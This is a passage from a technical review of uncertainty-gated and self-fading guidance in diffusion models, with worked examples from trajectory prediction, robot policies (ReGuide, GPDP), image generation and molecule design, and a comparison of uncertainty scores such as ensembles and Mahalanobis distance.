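| Stage of generation | δ = 0 | δ = 25 | δ = 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
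| Halfway | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| End | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For a familiar scene, guidance is strongest at the start and then weakens. For a very unfamiliar one, guidance starts at zero and rises to 0.1. The schedule reverses whenever δ is above 45, because the maximum weight is then lower than the minimum weight of 0.1.

Neumeier and colleagues use Ho and Salimans's original formula, so the category would still affect the prediction even at a weight of zero. If a scene fits its category badly, the gate stops amplifying the category's influence, but the system still predicts the car's path as if the scene belonged to that category. Removing the category completely might be worse, since it is the diffusion model's only information about the surrounding traffic.

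The experiments don't show whether this gate helps, because Neumeier and colleagues didn't test the system without it. The predicted paths were 1.37 metres from the true ones on average, compared with 1.79 metres for an earlier version of the system, but that version also adjusted its guidance to uncertainty. The new version also changed the training objective, the encoder and the sampling method, and averaged nine generated paths.

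### Guiding only between two thresholds

A guide can also be unnecessary when the default model is already doing well. The robot system ReGuide therefore closes its gate at both low and high scores. *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) explains that guidance can disturb a correct action if the robot is already close to the expert demonstrations, and that the guide has to make predictions outside its training data if the robot is too far from them.

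The default model is a diffusion policy trained on a small number of demonstrations. The guide is a dynamics model, as in DynaGuide. ReGuide divides each task into phases and picks a set of target states from the demonstrations for each phase. Its score ℓ is roughly the distance from the predicted state to the nearest target for the current phase, and the guide pushes the plan in the direction that reduces this distance. The gate is

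guidance on if ℓ_low < ℓ < ℓ_high, and off otherwise

The thresholds are percentiles of the distances found in the demonstrations for each phase. One set of experiments used the 50th and 90th percentiles. If these correspond to distances of 2 and 5, a plan with a predicted distance of 3 gets guidance, while plans at 1 and 8 run without it. Without guidance, the ordinary diffusion policy controls the robot.

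On a simulated task called Transport, the default policy succeeded in 46.6% of 950 attempts. A gate with only the lower threshold raised this by 1.4 percentage points, and one with both thresholds raised it by 4.4 points, to about 51%. The standard error of the default policy's result was 1.4 points, so the lower threshold alone may have had no effect. The result with both thresholds is more convincing, but it comes from only one task, and the measurements vary. In another Transport experiment with apparently the same main settings, the success rate was 53.6%.

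The quality of the guide mattered at least as much as the gate. With both thresholds in place but only one target state per phase, guidance gave no improvement. With 50 targets per phase it reached 53.6%, and with 150 it fell to 47.6%.

The score comes from the guide itself, so it can miss the guide's errors. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar action will lead to a state near the targets, the distance will be small or moderate, and the upper threshold won't detect the error. A separate measure of how familiar the current situation is to the dynamics model might detect it.

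Across the four tasks in the main experiments, the effect on individual attempts was modest, ranging from less than one percentage point to almost five. Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues got much larger improvements by adding successful guided attempts to the policy's training data. On the task Can, for example, success rose from 49% to 72% after two rounds of this training. They used the gate in collecting this data, but the 72% is the retrained policy's success rate and doesn't measure the gate's effect while the robot is working.

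### When guidance rises with uncertainty

Some systems use uncertainty to choose the guidance weight but don't fall back to the unguided model as uncertainty rises. In *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026) train a flow-matching network to predict a variance along with each velocity. Their method, UA-Flow, uses this variance to estimate the error in the predicted velocity. Their rule for classifier-free guidance, UCFG, then picks the weight that minimizes the variance of the combined prediction.

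For one pixel value, let s_c be the predicted standard deviation with the label and s_u the one without it. The combined prediction is (1 + λ) · conditional − λ · unconditional, where λ is the guidance weight. If the errors in the two predictions rise and fall together perfectly, the variance of the combination is

((1 + λ)s_c − λs_u)² = (s_c − λ(s_u − s_c))²

If s_c is smaller than s_u, increasing λ reduces the expression inside the brackets until it reaches zero at

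λ = s_c / (s_u − s_c)

If s_c is larger than s_u, any guidance increases the variance, so the best weight is zero. If they are equal, every weight gives the same variance, and zero is the simplest choice. With s_u fixed at 1, the rule gives these weights:

| Deviation with the label, s_c | Chosen weight λ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

Raising the conditional model's uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes guidance nine times as strong, and a small further increase removes it completely. The weight depends on the gap between the two deviations, so a conditional prediction that is only slightly more certain than the unconditional one calls for a very large weight. A real system has many pixel values but chooses one weight for all of them, which it finds in the same way:

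λ = Σ s_c(s_u − s_c) / Σ (s_u − s_c)², or zero if this is negative

UCFG also limits the weight to a maximum. With a limit of 1.5, the 9 in the table would become 1.5.

The large weights also depend on the assumption that the errors are perfectly correlated. If the correlation is 0.99 instead of 1, minimizing the full variance formula gives a weight of about 2.9 where the simple rule gives 9. If the correlation is 0.9, the same minimization gives a weight of zero. Lao Beyer and Karaman measured a correlation of 0.993 between the conditional and unconditional velocities, but two predictions can be very similar without having perfectly correlated errors.

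Like the highway model's gate, UCFG still uses the conditional model when the guidance weight is zero, so it doesn't fall back to an unconditional model.

The rule improved image quality on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The best constant weight gave an FID of 4.48 and UCFG gave 4.30, each averaged over three runs. Recall rose from 0.50 to 0.52, while precision, the share of generated images that look realistic, fell from 0.78 to 0.77. UCFG's results worsened much less when the maximum weight was set too high. But the benefit depended on how the network learned its variances. Without a correction that mainly affects the first tenth of generation, UCFG's best FID was 4.67, worse than with a constant weight.

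Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, have another rule that can strengthen guidance. It raises the weight when the half-finished sample stops matching the prompt:

λ = q / (q − (1 − π))

Here q is the probability of the prompt given the sample, divided by the prompt's prior probability, and π reflects how well the conditional model has learned its task. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary conditional model. With π = 0.9, the weight is 1.01 if q is 10, 1.11 if q is 1, and 2 if q is 0.2, so samples that already match the prompt get almost no extra guidance.

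This weight depends on how much the sample needs guidance, whereas PGDM's depends on how reliable the guide is likely to be. The two can conflict on an unfamiliar prompt. The samples may match it badly and so need more guidance, but the model's estimate of what counts as a good match may also be wrong, which is a reason to use less. ReGuide accounts for both with a lower threshold that withholds guidance the robot doesn't need and an upper threshold that withholds guidance that is probably unreliable.

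### Separating the gate from a schedule

A gate can improve results even if its uncertainty score contains no useful information about the input. One reason is that it usually lowers the average guidance weight, which helps if the original weight was too high. Another is that a score recomputed during generation tends to change with the noise level, so the gate also acts as a time schedule for the weight.

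Guidance schedules are effective without measuring uncertainty. In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed that image generators did better when guidance was applied only at some noise levels. Koulischer and colleagues explain that guidance at the start pushes samples towards the same broad layout, which reduces variety. Near the end it makes little difference, because the conditional and unconditional predictions are almost the same. In their tests, the feedback rule clearly beat constant guidance but was only competitive with guidance in a fixed interval, so a comparison with constant guidance alone would have overstated the value of adapting to each sample.

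A fair test therefore needs a control that has the same average guidance weight at each stage of generation but doesn't use the uncertainty score. Suppose half of the test inputs are familiar and half are unfamiliar, and generation has an early and a late stage.

| Method | Early weight | Late weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, familiar input | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Gate, unfamiliar input | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Time-schedule control, every input | 0.2 | 1.0 |
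| Constant control, every input | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three methods have the same average weight, 0.6. If the time schedule beats the constant weight, the timing helps. If the gate also beats the time schedule, adjusting the weight to each input helps too. If the gate and the schedule do equally well, developers can drop the uncertainty score, which saves computation.

PGDM's weight doesn't change during generation, so a control for its gate would be a constant weight equal to the gate's average. When Lin, Si and colleagues removed the gate, they instead kept the maximum weight fixed, so the constant version appears to have guided every input at full strength. Strong guidance raised the error on the dance data, so the gate may have helped there partly by weakening guidance overall.

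ReGuide has a similar problem. Adding an upper threshold turns guidance off more often, and the Transport experiment can't separate the effect of doing so from the effect of turning it off in the right situations. A control that turns guidance off equally often but at random moments could help separate them.

Lao Beyer and Karaman made a stronger comparison by testing 15 constant weights and using the best one, so it is unlikely that UCFG won only by having a better average weight. But its weights usually started small and grew during generation, and a fixed schedule with the same rise might account for some or all of the improvement from 4.48 to 4.30. In familiar scenes, the highway model's guidance instead starts at its strongest and then weakens. If early guidance reduces variety in traffic predictions as it does in images, that schedule could make the system worse at its intended task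 of predicting several possible paths.

Another useful control shuffles the gate's weights among the inputs, giving each input the complete sequence of weights chosen for another. The weights are then the same overall but no longer match the scores. Developers should report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because if few test inputs are unfamiliar, even a gate that works perfectly on them will hardly change the average.

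## Can a guide be built so that it fades by itself?

A guide can do without a separate gate if its own formula weakens the push where it has little data. This is possible when the guide predicts a bell curve over good outputs instead of a single score. The curve's centre m is the output that the guide favours, and its variance v should be large where the guide is unreliable. The gradient of the curve's log-probability at a point x is

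(m − x) / v

The push towards m is therefore proportional to 1/v, which statisticians call the *precision*. Putting this gradient into the guided denoising step, with step variance Σ and the default model's mean μ, gives

guided mean = μ + (Σ/v) · (m − μ)

Suppose μ is 0.5, m is 0.8 and Σ is 0.2. A guide with variance v = 1 moves the mean to 0.56, and one with v = 10 moves it only to 0.506. The ratio Σ/v acts as the guidance weight, so there is no threshold to choose.

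The formula is an approximation that works when v is much larger than Σ. With v = 0.05, it moves the mean to 1.7, far past the 0.8 that the guide favours. The exact product of the two bell curves uses Σ/(Σ + v) instead of Σ/v, which gives a mean of 0.74. A guide of this kind can therefore overshoot where it has the most data, unless developers use the exact formula or set a minimum variance.

### Gaussian process regression

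The guide's variance also needs to rise as inputs move away from its training data. A neural network can output a variance, but ordinary training constrains it only on the training examples, so it could take any value elsewhere. In Gaussian process regression, the variance rises by construction.

The method starts with a belief about the answer before it has any data. For every input, the answer follows a bell curve around a preset average, usually zero, with a *prior variance* σ_p². A function called the kernel then sets how closely the answers for two inputs s₁ and s₂ should agree. A common choice is

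k = σ_p² · exp(−‖s₁ − s₂‖² / 2ℓ²)

The kernel is largest when the inputs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

With one training example, whose observed answer is a, the prediction for a new input is

mean = k · a / (σ_p² + σ_n²)

variance = σ_p² − k² / (σ_p² + σ_n²)

Here k is the kernel between the new input and the example, and σ_n² is the variance of the noise in the observed answer. With more examples, matrices replace these numbers, but the mean is still a weighted sum of the observed answers, and nearby examples still reduce the variance.

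The table uses an observed answer of 1, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and a length scale of 1.

| Distance from the example | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Once the settings are fixed, the variance depends on where the training inputs are, not on their answers, so it measures mostly epistemic uncertainty. But the variance still falls when two nearly identical examples have opposite answers. Doubling the number of examples also makes the exact calculation take about eight times as long.

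### A robot policy with a Gaussian process as its guide

*Overcoming Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Process Diffusion Policy* (Horprasert, Apriaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of guide to control a simulated robot. In its system, GPDP, the default model is a diffusion policy that imitates about a million recorded steps, half from expert behaviour and half from weaker attempts that ended early. The guide is meant to push the policy towards better actions than those it imitates.

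They build the guide in three steps:

1. Train a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state.
2. Go through the states in the best recorded attempt. For each one, draw several candidate actions from the default policy and keep the action with the highest estimated reward.
3. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts the kept action from the state.

While the robot is running, the Gaussian process predicts a mean action and a variance from the current state. The formula for the guided mean uses both to shift each denoising step, with the same variance for all six joints.

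The guide learns from a single attempt because the exact calculation is practical for only a few thousand examples. A state can therefore be unfamiliar to the guide but common in the default policy's data. Horprasert and colleagues want the policy to act without guidance in states unfamiliar to the guide, but only if the default policy was trained on them.

The kernel has one length scale for all 17 numbers that describe the robot's state. A change in a measurement that hardly matters for the next action can therefore cause a false closing, by weakening the guide as much as a change in an important measurement would.

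### The pull that remains far from the data

Horprasert and colleagues conclude that the guidance term vanishes far from the Gaussian process's data, leaving the unguided policy. But their formula leads to this result only if the prior variance is much larger than the step variance. Far from the data, the guide's mean returns to zero and its variance returns to σ_p², which is a finite number. The guided mean is then

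μ − (Σ/σ_p²) · μ

With a step variance of 0.2, a prior variance of 1 and a default mean of 0.5, the guided mean is 0.4. Raising the prior variance to 100 gives 0.499, which is almost the unguided value. The exact formula still gives 0.42 with a prior variance of 1, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem.

The pull remains because a Gaussian process without data still predicts that the right action is near zero. For this robot, an action of zero means the motors apply no force. The guide therefore weakens the robot's movements in unfamiliar states, which could be harmful if the robot needs a strong push to get up.

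The size of the effect in GPDP depends on the prior variance. One version of the paper fixes σ_p at 2, which makes the prior variance 4. Another fits σ_p to the data but doesn't report the fitted value. GPDP uses five denoising steps, so each one is large. Under the usual formula for its noise schedule, the step variance falls from about 0.83 at the first step to 0.20 at the last. With a prior variance of 4, the pull removes about 21% of the mean at the first step and 5% at the last.

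The combined effect of these reductions depends on the default policy and isn't simply their product. If the policy strongly favours one action, later denoising steps correct the earlier pulls, and the final action is about 5% too small. If several actions are plausible under the policy, the early pulls can also raise the probability of the less likely ones.

One way to remove the pull is to count only the precision that the data added, by replacing 1/v with

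1/v − 1/σ_p²

This is zero when the variance equals its prior value. The next table applies both formulas to the Gaussian process with one training example, again with a default mean of 0.5 and a step variance of 0.2.

| Distance from the example | Guided mean, GPDP's formula | Guided mean, added precision only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

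With GPDP's formula, the model is nearly unguided at a distance of 1, where the guide's mean happens to be close to the default model's. The guidance then gets stronger as the input becomes less familiar. The alternative does return to the default model, but this follows from the algebra and GPDP's experiments didn't test it.

### The walking test

Horprasert and colleagues tested GPDP on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking. To create an unfamiliar situation, they disabled all the joints in one leg until the robot fell over, then restored them. The robot had to start earning reward again from the ground.

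The table compares the total reward of GPDP and three other policies over 10 runs of each. SAC-S, which generated the training data, chooses its actions partly at random. SAC-D is the same policy without the randomness. Diffusion-QL is another diffusion policy, trained to maximize reward.

| Policy | Normal conditions, average | After the fall, average | After the fall, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
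| SAC-S | 4,581 | 1,900 | 2,519 |
| SAC-D | 5,368 | 1,983 | 1,983 |
| Diffusion-QL | 5,326 | 1,764 | 1,893 |
| GPDP | 5,302 | 2,358 | 4,225 |

The paper's headline improvement of 68% to 123% compares GPDP's best run with the best runs of SAC-S and Diffusion-QL. GPDP's average reward was 19% to 34% higher than that of the three alternatives. That lead depends heavily on one run, as the other nine GPDP runs averaged about 2,150, 8% more than SAC-D. Horprasert and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the best and average results suggests inconsistent performance.

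SAC-D's average equals its best result, so its 10 runs probably all played out the same way. If so, they are closer to one measurement than to ten, and a slightly different fall might have changed the score considerably.

The experiment also can't show that fading caused the improvement, because Horprasert and colleagues didn't test the same diffusion policy without its guide. The policy alone might have recovered just as well, or the remaining pull towards zero might have helped by calming the robot's movements. Testing the policy with the guide switched off throughout, and again with the guide's variance held constant, would help separate these explanations. Recording the size of the push before and after the fall would show whether the guide faded at all.

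Three of the researchers have since applied a similar combination to driving. In *Autonomous vehicle control based on diffusion policy learning via Gaussian Process Regression* (2026), Horprasert, Su and Mihaylova use the Gaussian process to detect uncertainty for a diffusion policy that imitates expert drivers. In simulated traffic whose conditions changed over time, overall vehicle speed was about 30% higher than with the comparison methods. This is useful evidence about the whole system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weakening guidance either.

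### Training a neural network to fade

Gaussian processes become impractical with hundreds of thousands of training examples, which are common in molecule design. Klarner, Rudner and colleagues instead trained a neural network to behave somewhat like a Gaussian process (*Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design*, 2024). The network outputs a predicted score and a variance. It trains on labelled examples and a *context set* of unlabelled molecules, which represent other inputs it might receive.

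For the context molecules, training penalizes the network for predicting a score far from the average training label or a variance far from a high preset value. Training also fits its predictions to the true scores of the labelled examples. The labels should affect predictions more than the penalty does near the labelled data, and less farther away.

In the lemonade example, the rated recipes had at most four spoonfuls of sugar. Suppose the context set contained unrated recipes with up to ten. The predicted rating would rise until about four spoonfuls, fall back towards the average and then level off. At eight spoonfuls, the gradient would be close to zero instead of 1.

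The penalty also discourages the network from giving very different scores to similar molecules. For a batch of context molecules, let d be the list of differences between the predicted scores and the average label. The penalty is

dᵀ K⁻¹ d, where K = σ · (similarity matrix) + τ · (identity matrix)

The settings σ and τ control how smooth the predictions must be and how close they must stay to the average. Suppose two molecules have a similarity of 1 to each other and to themselves, with σ = 1 and τ = 0.1. If both predictions are 0.2 above average, the penalty is about 0.04, but if one is 0.2 above and the other 0.2 below, the penalty is 0.8. The network can thus learn that a whole family of molecules is promising, but the penalty strongly discourages abrupt changes within the family, which would produce large and unreliable gradients.

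Klarner and colleagues measure similarity with an untrained copy of the network, whose random parameters preserve some information about a molecule's structure. They also vary σ and τ with the noise level during training, and results got worse when they kept them constant or used other schedules.

The guide's push comes only from the gradient of the predicted score, so reporting high variance doesn't directly weaken it. The push fades where the predicted score becomes flat. This avoids GPDP's remaining pull towards zero, but the guide can still push molecules in the region between its labelled data and where the prediction flattens. If the nearest labelled molecules are worse than average, the prediction has to rise on the way to the unfamiliar region, and the guide then pushes molecules away from its data.

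### Results for molecules and proteins

In the largest set of experiments, the guide was trained on the worse half of 250,000 labelled molecules, and the aim was to generate molecules as good as those in the better half. The default generator was trained on a random, unlabelled sample of both halves, so its training data included molecules from the better half, which the guide's data lacked. The context set had 500,000 other molecules.

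Klarner and colleagues generated 3,000 molecules with each guide and kept those that were new, drug-like and easy to make. The table shows the average binding score of the best 5% of these for three proteins. A score of 1 matches the best molecule in the better half.

| How the guide was trained | PARP1 | Factor VII | 5-HT1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Best domain adaptation method | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
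| Full context set | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Random 1% of the context set | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Most similar 10% of the context set | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Least similar 10% of the context set | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Domain adaptation methods also use the unlabelled molecules, but they change how the network represents molecules instead of constraining its predictions. The context-trained guide did much better than these methods, so access to more molecules doesn't fully explain its results. The choice of molecules also mattered. The 10% most similar to the labelled data worked about as well as the full set, while a random 1% brought little or no benefit over standard training.

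The settings for all the methods were chosen using labels from the better half, so the comparison is fair in this respect. In a real project, however, researchers often have no labelled examples of the unusually good molecules they hope to find, so they may choose worse settings.

These experiments are better evidence that the guide gives useful directions on unfamiliar molecules than that it fades. Klarner and colleagues followed an existing system that appears to rescale the guide's gradient to a set fraction of the generator's own. With such rescaling, a flatter prediction would not weaken the guide's push. If the fraction is one half and the generator's gradient has length 10, the push has length 5 whether the guide's original gradient had length 3 or 0.03.

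The guide's target prediction for unfamiliar molecules is also inconsistent. The main description gives the average training label, but a formula for the small-molecule experiments gives the maximum. If the experiments used the maximum, the guide was trained to predict that unfamiliar molecules are as good as the best ones in its training data, which would encourage exploration instead of caution.

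This system wouldn't return to the original generator even if the guide's push were exactly zero. It also reduces the generator's own gradient by 20% to encourage novelty, and that reduction remains when the guide is off.

A second set of experiments, on molecules made of fused carbon rings, did include the generator without guidance. The goal was to lower a score that combined electronic properties. The average score was 0.45 without guidance, and a context-trained guide lowered it to 0.39 at a guidance weight of 2 and 0.34 at a weight of 4. Stronger guidance produced more new molecules but less variety.

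The full context set in these experiments included every molecule outside the training set, so it contained the held-out target molecules without their labels. When Klarner and colleagues removed the most relevant context molecules, the advantage shrank. A guide trained this way may therefore depend on its developers predicting fairly well what kinds of molecules the generator will produce.

The protein experiments redesigned parts of antibodies to contain more beta sheets, a common folded structure. Standard guides did well close to the training data. Farther away, the context-trained guide produced proteins with more beta sheets than standard guides did at the same estimated naturalness, which is the probability a separate protein model assigns to the sequence.

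The method adds no computing time during generation. Training took about 0.08 seconds per batch in the small-molecule experiments, compared with 0.02 for standard training. The added time is modest because the guides are small.

More recent molecule systems use uncertainty earlier, while training the generator. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) describes fine-tuning a diffusion model with a signal from property predictors whose uncertainty estimates had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.10. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) presents two strategies for language models that write molecules as text. One makes uncertainty a training objective, and the other uses it to change the size of each update.

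Neither approach gives an operator the same fallback as a gate. A smaller training update limits how much an unreliable prediction changes the generator, but the change stays in its parameters. To return to the unguided model, the operator needs a copy saved before the training.

### Built-in fading or an explicit gate?

A guide that fades by itself has no explicit threshold, but developers' choices still determine when it fades. The fading depends on the prior variance and length scale in a Gaussian process, and on the context set and penalty strength in a context-trained network. These settings are harder to interpret than a rule such as "no guidance above a score of 0.5", and developers can change the fallback without noticing.

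Other parts of the system can also cancel the fading, such as a step that rescales gradients. *Latent Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Surrogate Likelihood Guidance for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026), which deals with inferring hidden properties of physical systems from measurements, uses such a step for a practical reason. In theory, the strength of guidance should be inversely proportional to the variance of the measurement noise, but the gradient passes through two learned components that can make it much too large or too small. The method therefore gives every gradient the same length and sets the weight with an explicit rule based on the noise level and the amount of data. This makes guidance more stable, but it removes differences in gradient size, so only the weight can reflect how far to trust the guide.

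An explicit gate is easier to add to an existing guide, and it can set the weight to exactly zero. It also records when it closed, which helps developers investigate failures. But it needs a separate uncertainty score. Built-in fading can be more selective, because a context-trained guide can have a flat prediction in one direction and a useful gradient in another. A gate with a single weight weakens the guidance in every direction at once.

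Developers can test either design by running the generator twice from the same random noise, with and without the guide, on inputs increasingly unlike the guide's training data. The difference between the outputs should shrink to zero. For GPDP with a prior variance of 4, the calculation above suggests that the difference would level off at about 5% of the action when the default policy strongly favours one action.

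The two designs can also be combined. A Gaussian process supplies a variance that a gate can use, so developers could let the guide fade smoothly and switch it off once the variance reaches, say, 95% of its prior value. A context-trained network also outputs a variance, but training it to be high on the context set doesn't guarantee that it will be high on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

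## Which uncertainty estimates can tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs?

A gate needs an estimate of the guide's uncertainty, but many published scores measure the uncertainty of another part of the system, such as the generator. Even when a score does measure the guide's uncertainty, it can be low on inputs that are nothing like the guide's training data.

### Whose uncertainty?

Some systems raise the guidance weight as uncertainty rises, which looks like the opposite of a gate. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) trains a simulated car to drive on a motorway. The learner gets noisy observations in which other vehicles disappear at random, and is guided by a teacher with exact information about the car and its nearest neighbours. During training, a penalty pulls the learner's actions towards the teacher's. The guidance weight sets the size of this penalty and rises from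 0.01 to 0.5 as the learner becomes more uncertain. After training, the learner drives without the teacher.

This rule and the usual gate can both be right. Suppose the default model and the guide each estimate the best action, with independent errors of variance v_d and v_g. The most accurate weighted average gives the guide this share:

v_d / (v_d + v_g)

| Default model's variance | Guide's variance | Guide's share |
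|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

When a teacher with full information guides a learner, the teacher stays reliable and the learner's uncertainty changes most, so guidance should increase with the learner's uncertainty. A typical guide has less training data than the default model, so the guide's uncertainty changes most, and guidance should decrease as that uncertainty rises. If a gate for such a guide used the default model's uncertainty instead, it would remove guidance where the default model needs it most. When both models are very uncertain, as in the last row, no guidance weight makes the result accurate.

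Five kinds of score are common, and they differ greatly in cost:

| Score | What it measures | Extra cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between several copies of a model | One run for each extra copy |
| Distance from the data | How far the input's features are from those of training examples | Very little |
| Predicted variance | A learned estimate of the model's squared error | Very little for one prediction |
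| Entropy | How evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities | Almost none |
| Likelihood | The probability density that a generative model assigns to the input | A run of that model |

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a set of copies of a model that developers train separately from different random starting parameters. Training pulls the copies' predictions together where there are many examples, but elsewhere they are free to differ. Haklidir's score is the average squared distance between the predictions of each pair:

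u = average of ‖f_i(x) − f_j(x)‖² over all pairs of copies

If three copies predict that a car will be at 10, 11 and 12 metres, the score is 2. If they predict 5, 11 and 20 metres, it is 114.

The main drawback of using several copies is the computation needed to train and run them all. Haklidir's five copies were tiny networks and added only about 25% to the training time, but five copies of a large guide would take about five times as much computation as one. Monte Carlo dropout needs less because it uses a single network, though it must still run that network several times while randomly switching off parts of it. The network must also have been trained with dropout, which *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (De Vita and Belagiannis, 2024) describes as uncommon for diffusion models.

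An ensemble misses errors that all its copies share. Haklidir's copies predict the learner's next observation, in which a hidden vehicle appears as a row of zeros. The copies can agree by all predicting those zeros, even when half of the vehicles are hidden. With half hidden, the guidance weight fell almost to its minimum within about the first 3,000 of 50,000 training steps.

A schedule that lowered the weight steadily, without any uncertainty score, had an average return of 116.5, compared with 89.2 for the ensemble rule and 105.6 for a constant weight of 0.1. There were only three runs of each, but the schedule's worst run beat the ensemble rule's best. Haklidir suggests training the copies to predict the complete traffic scene, including hidden vehicles, but hasn't tested this.

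An ensemble gate also made little difference in DOSER, a system that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, built to train robot policies from a fixed set of recordings. When the policy proposes an unfamiliar action, a dynamics model predicts the next state, and DOSER uses that prediction to decide whether to encourage or penalize the action. In an extra experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five dynamics models and measured the variance of their predictions:

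u = (1/5) · Σ ‖s_k − s̄‖²

Here s_k is the next state that model k predicts, and s̄ is the average of the five predictions. DOSER ignored the prediction and treated the action as harmful when this variance exceeded a threshold, the 99th percentile of the variance on the recorded data.

The gate rejected fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable improvement on a simulated running robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dynamics model may already have been accurate enough on these actions, or that five copies of it may have been too few. The same result would occur if the copies shared an error. Comparing the accepted predictions with the simulator's true next states would help separate these explanations.

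The models in an ensemble can agree on an unfamiliar input because they all predict it correctly. In a smaller test by Wang and colleagues, an agent moved along a line, and an ensemble often gave unfamiliar actions low uncertainty scores. They count this as a failure to detect those actions. But if the next position is the old position plus the step, the models may all have learned that rule and predicted correctly outside their data. A gate should leave the guide on when this happens, so a test that only measures how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs can underrate a score that works well for gating.

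### Separating disagreement from noise

Variance between copies can also be misleading when the outcome itself is random. Copies trained on noisy data may differ slightly by chance, and the size of those differences depends on the noise. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore have each copy predict a bell curve instead of a single value, and measure the divergence between the curves:

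u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve)

H = −log ∫ p² is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It was chosen because it has an exact formula for mixtures of bell curves. The first term includes both the noise and the disagreement, and the second includes only the noise, so their difference mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two copies predict values that are 2 apart. The variance between their predictions is 1, however wide each copy's curve is. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, the curves barely overlap and the divergence is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two copies. If each has a standard deviation of 4, the curves almost coincide and the divergence is 0.03.

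Seo and colleagues use this score in a safety filter, which overrides a robot's planned action when a world model predicts a failure or is too uncertain about the result. The fallback is a policy trained to keep the robot safe, rather than a guided system's default model. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives the results of 1,000 attempts with each filter. All thresholds were chosen using the same calibration set.

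| Uncertainty score in the filter | Success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Variance between copies | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Likelihood | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The robot finished the task more often when the filter used the divergence instead of the variance between copies, because the filter overrode 38% of actions rather than 51%. The divergence didn't prevent more failures, but it probably reduced the equivalent of false closings in a gate.

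The difference was much smaller in a simpler test with a simulated car. The filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 94% with the divergence and 93% with the variance between copies. Raising the divergence threshold by 0.3 lowered the 94% to 71%, so a badly chosen threshold reduced accuracy far more than using the variance did.

The ensemble is also separate from the world model whose errors it should detect, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement among its members may not match the world model's uncertainty. The same problem can arise when developers add a small ensemble to an existing guide because training five full copies of the guide would take too much compute.

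### Distance from the training data

The distance between an input and the training data is usually more informative when a system measures it in feature space. The features h are the numbers in one of the network's late layers, which summarize the input. The *Mahalanobis distance* d, which the highway model's gate reads, compares them with the average features of the training data, μ:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

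Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are independent, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, then squares and adds the results. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has one of 1. An input that differs from the average by 10 in only the first feature has a distance of 1, but an input that differs by 10 in only the second has a distance of 10.

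*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the usual version for classifiers, which computes an average feature vector for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest class. Developers who have an existing guide's training data can add this score without retraining the guide. The guide already computes the features, so the score adds only a few matrix calculations.

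The Mahalanobis score works best when the features of each class form a bell-shaped cluster, but real features often don't. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) report that Mahalanobis scores are among the most effective for detecting unfamiliar inputs on large photograph datasets, but that their performance varies considerably between networks. They link this variation to large differences in the length of the feature vectors. Dividing each vector by its length consistently improved detection in tests on 44 networks.

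The distances to the other classes also help tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs. A familiar photograph of a husky should be close to the husky average and far from every other class. An unfamiliar animal might be just as close to the husky average but also fairly close to several others. *MahaVar* (2026) therefore adds the variance of the distances across classes to the usual score.

This type of score can miss differences that the network's features don't capture. A classifier trained to separate huskies from wolves doesn't need a feature that separates either from a fox, so the fox's features may fall inside one of the two clusters. Features also change as a diffusion model removes noise, so a gate that recomputes the distance during generation needs a separate average and covariance matrix for each noise level. Otherwise, it may mistake ordinary noise for an unfamiliar input.

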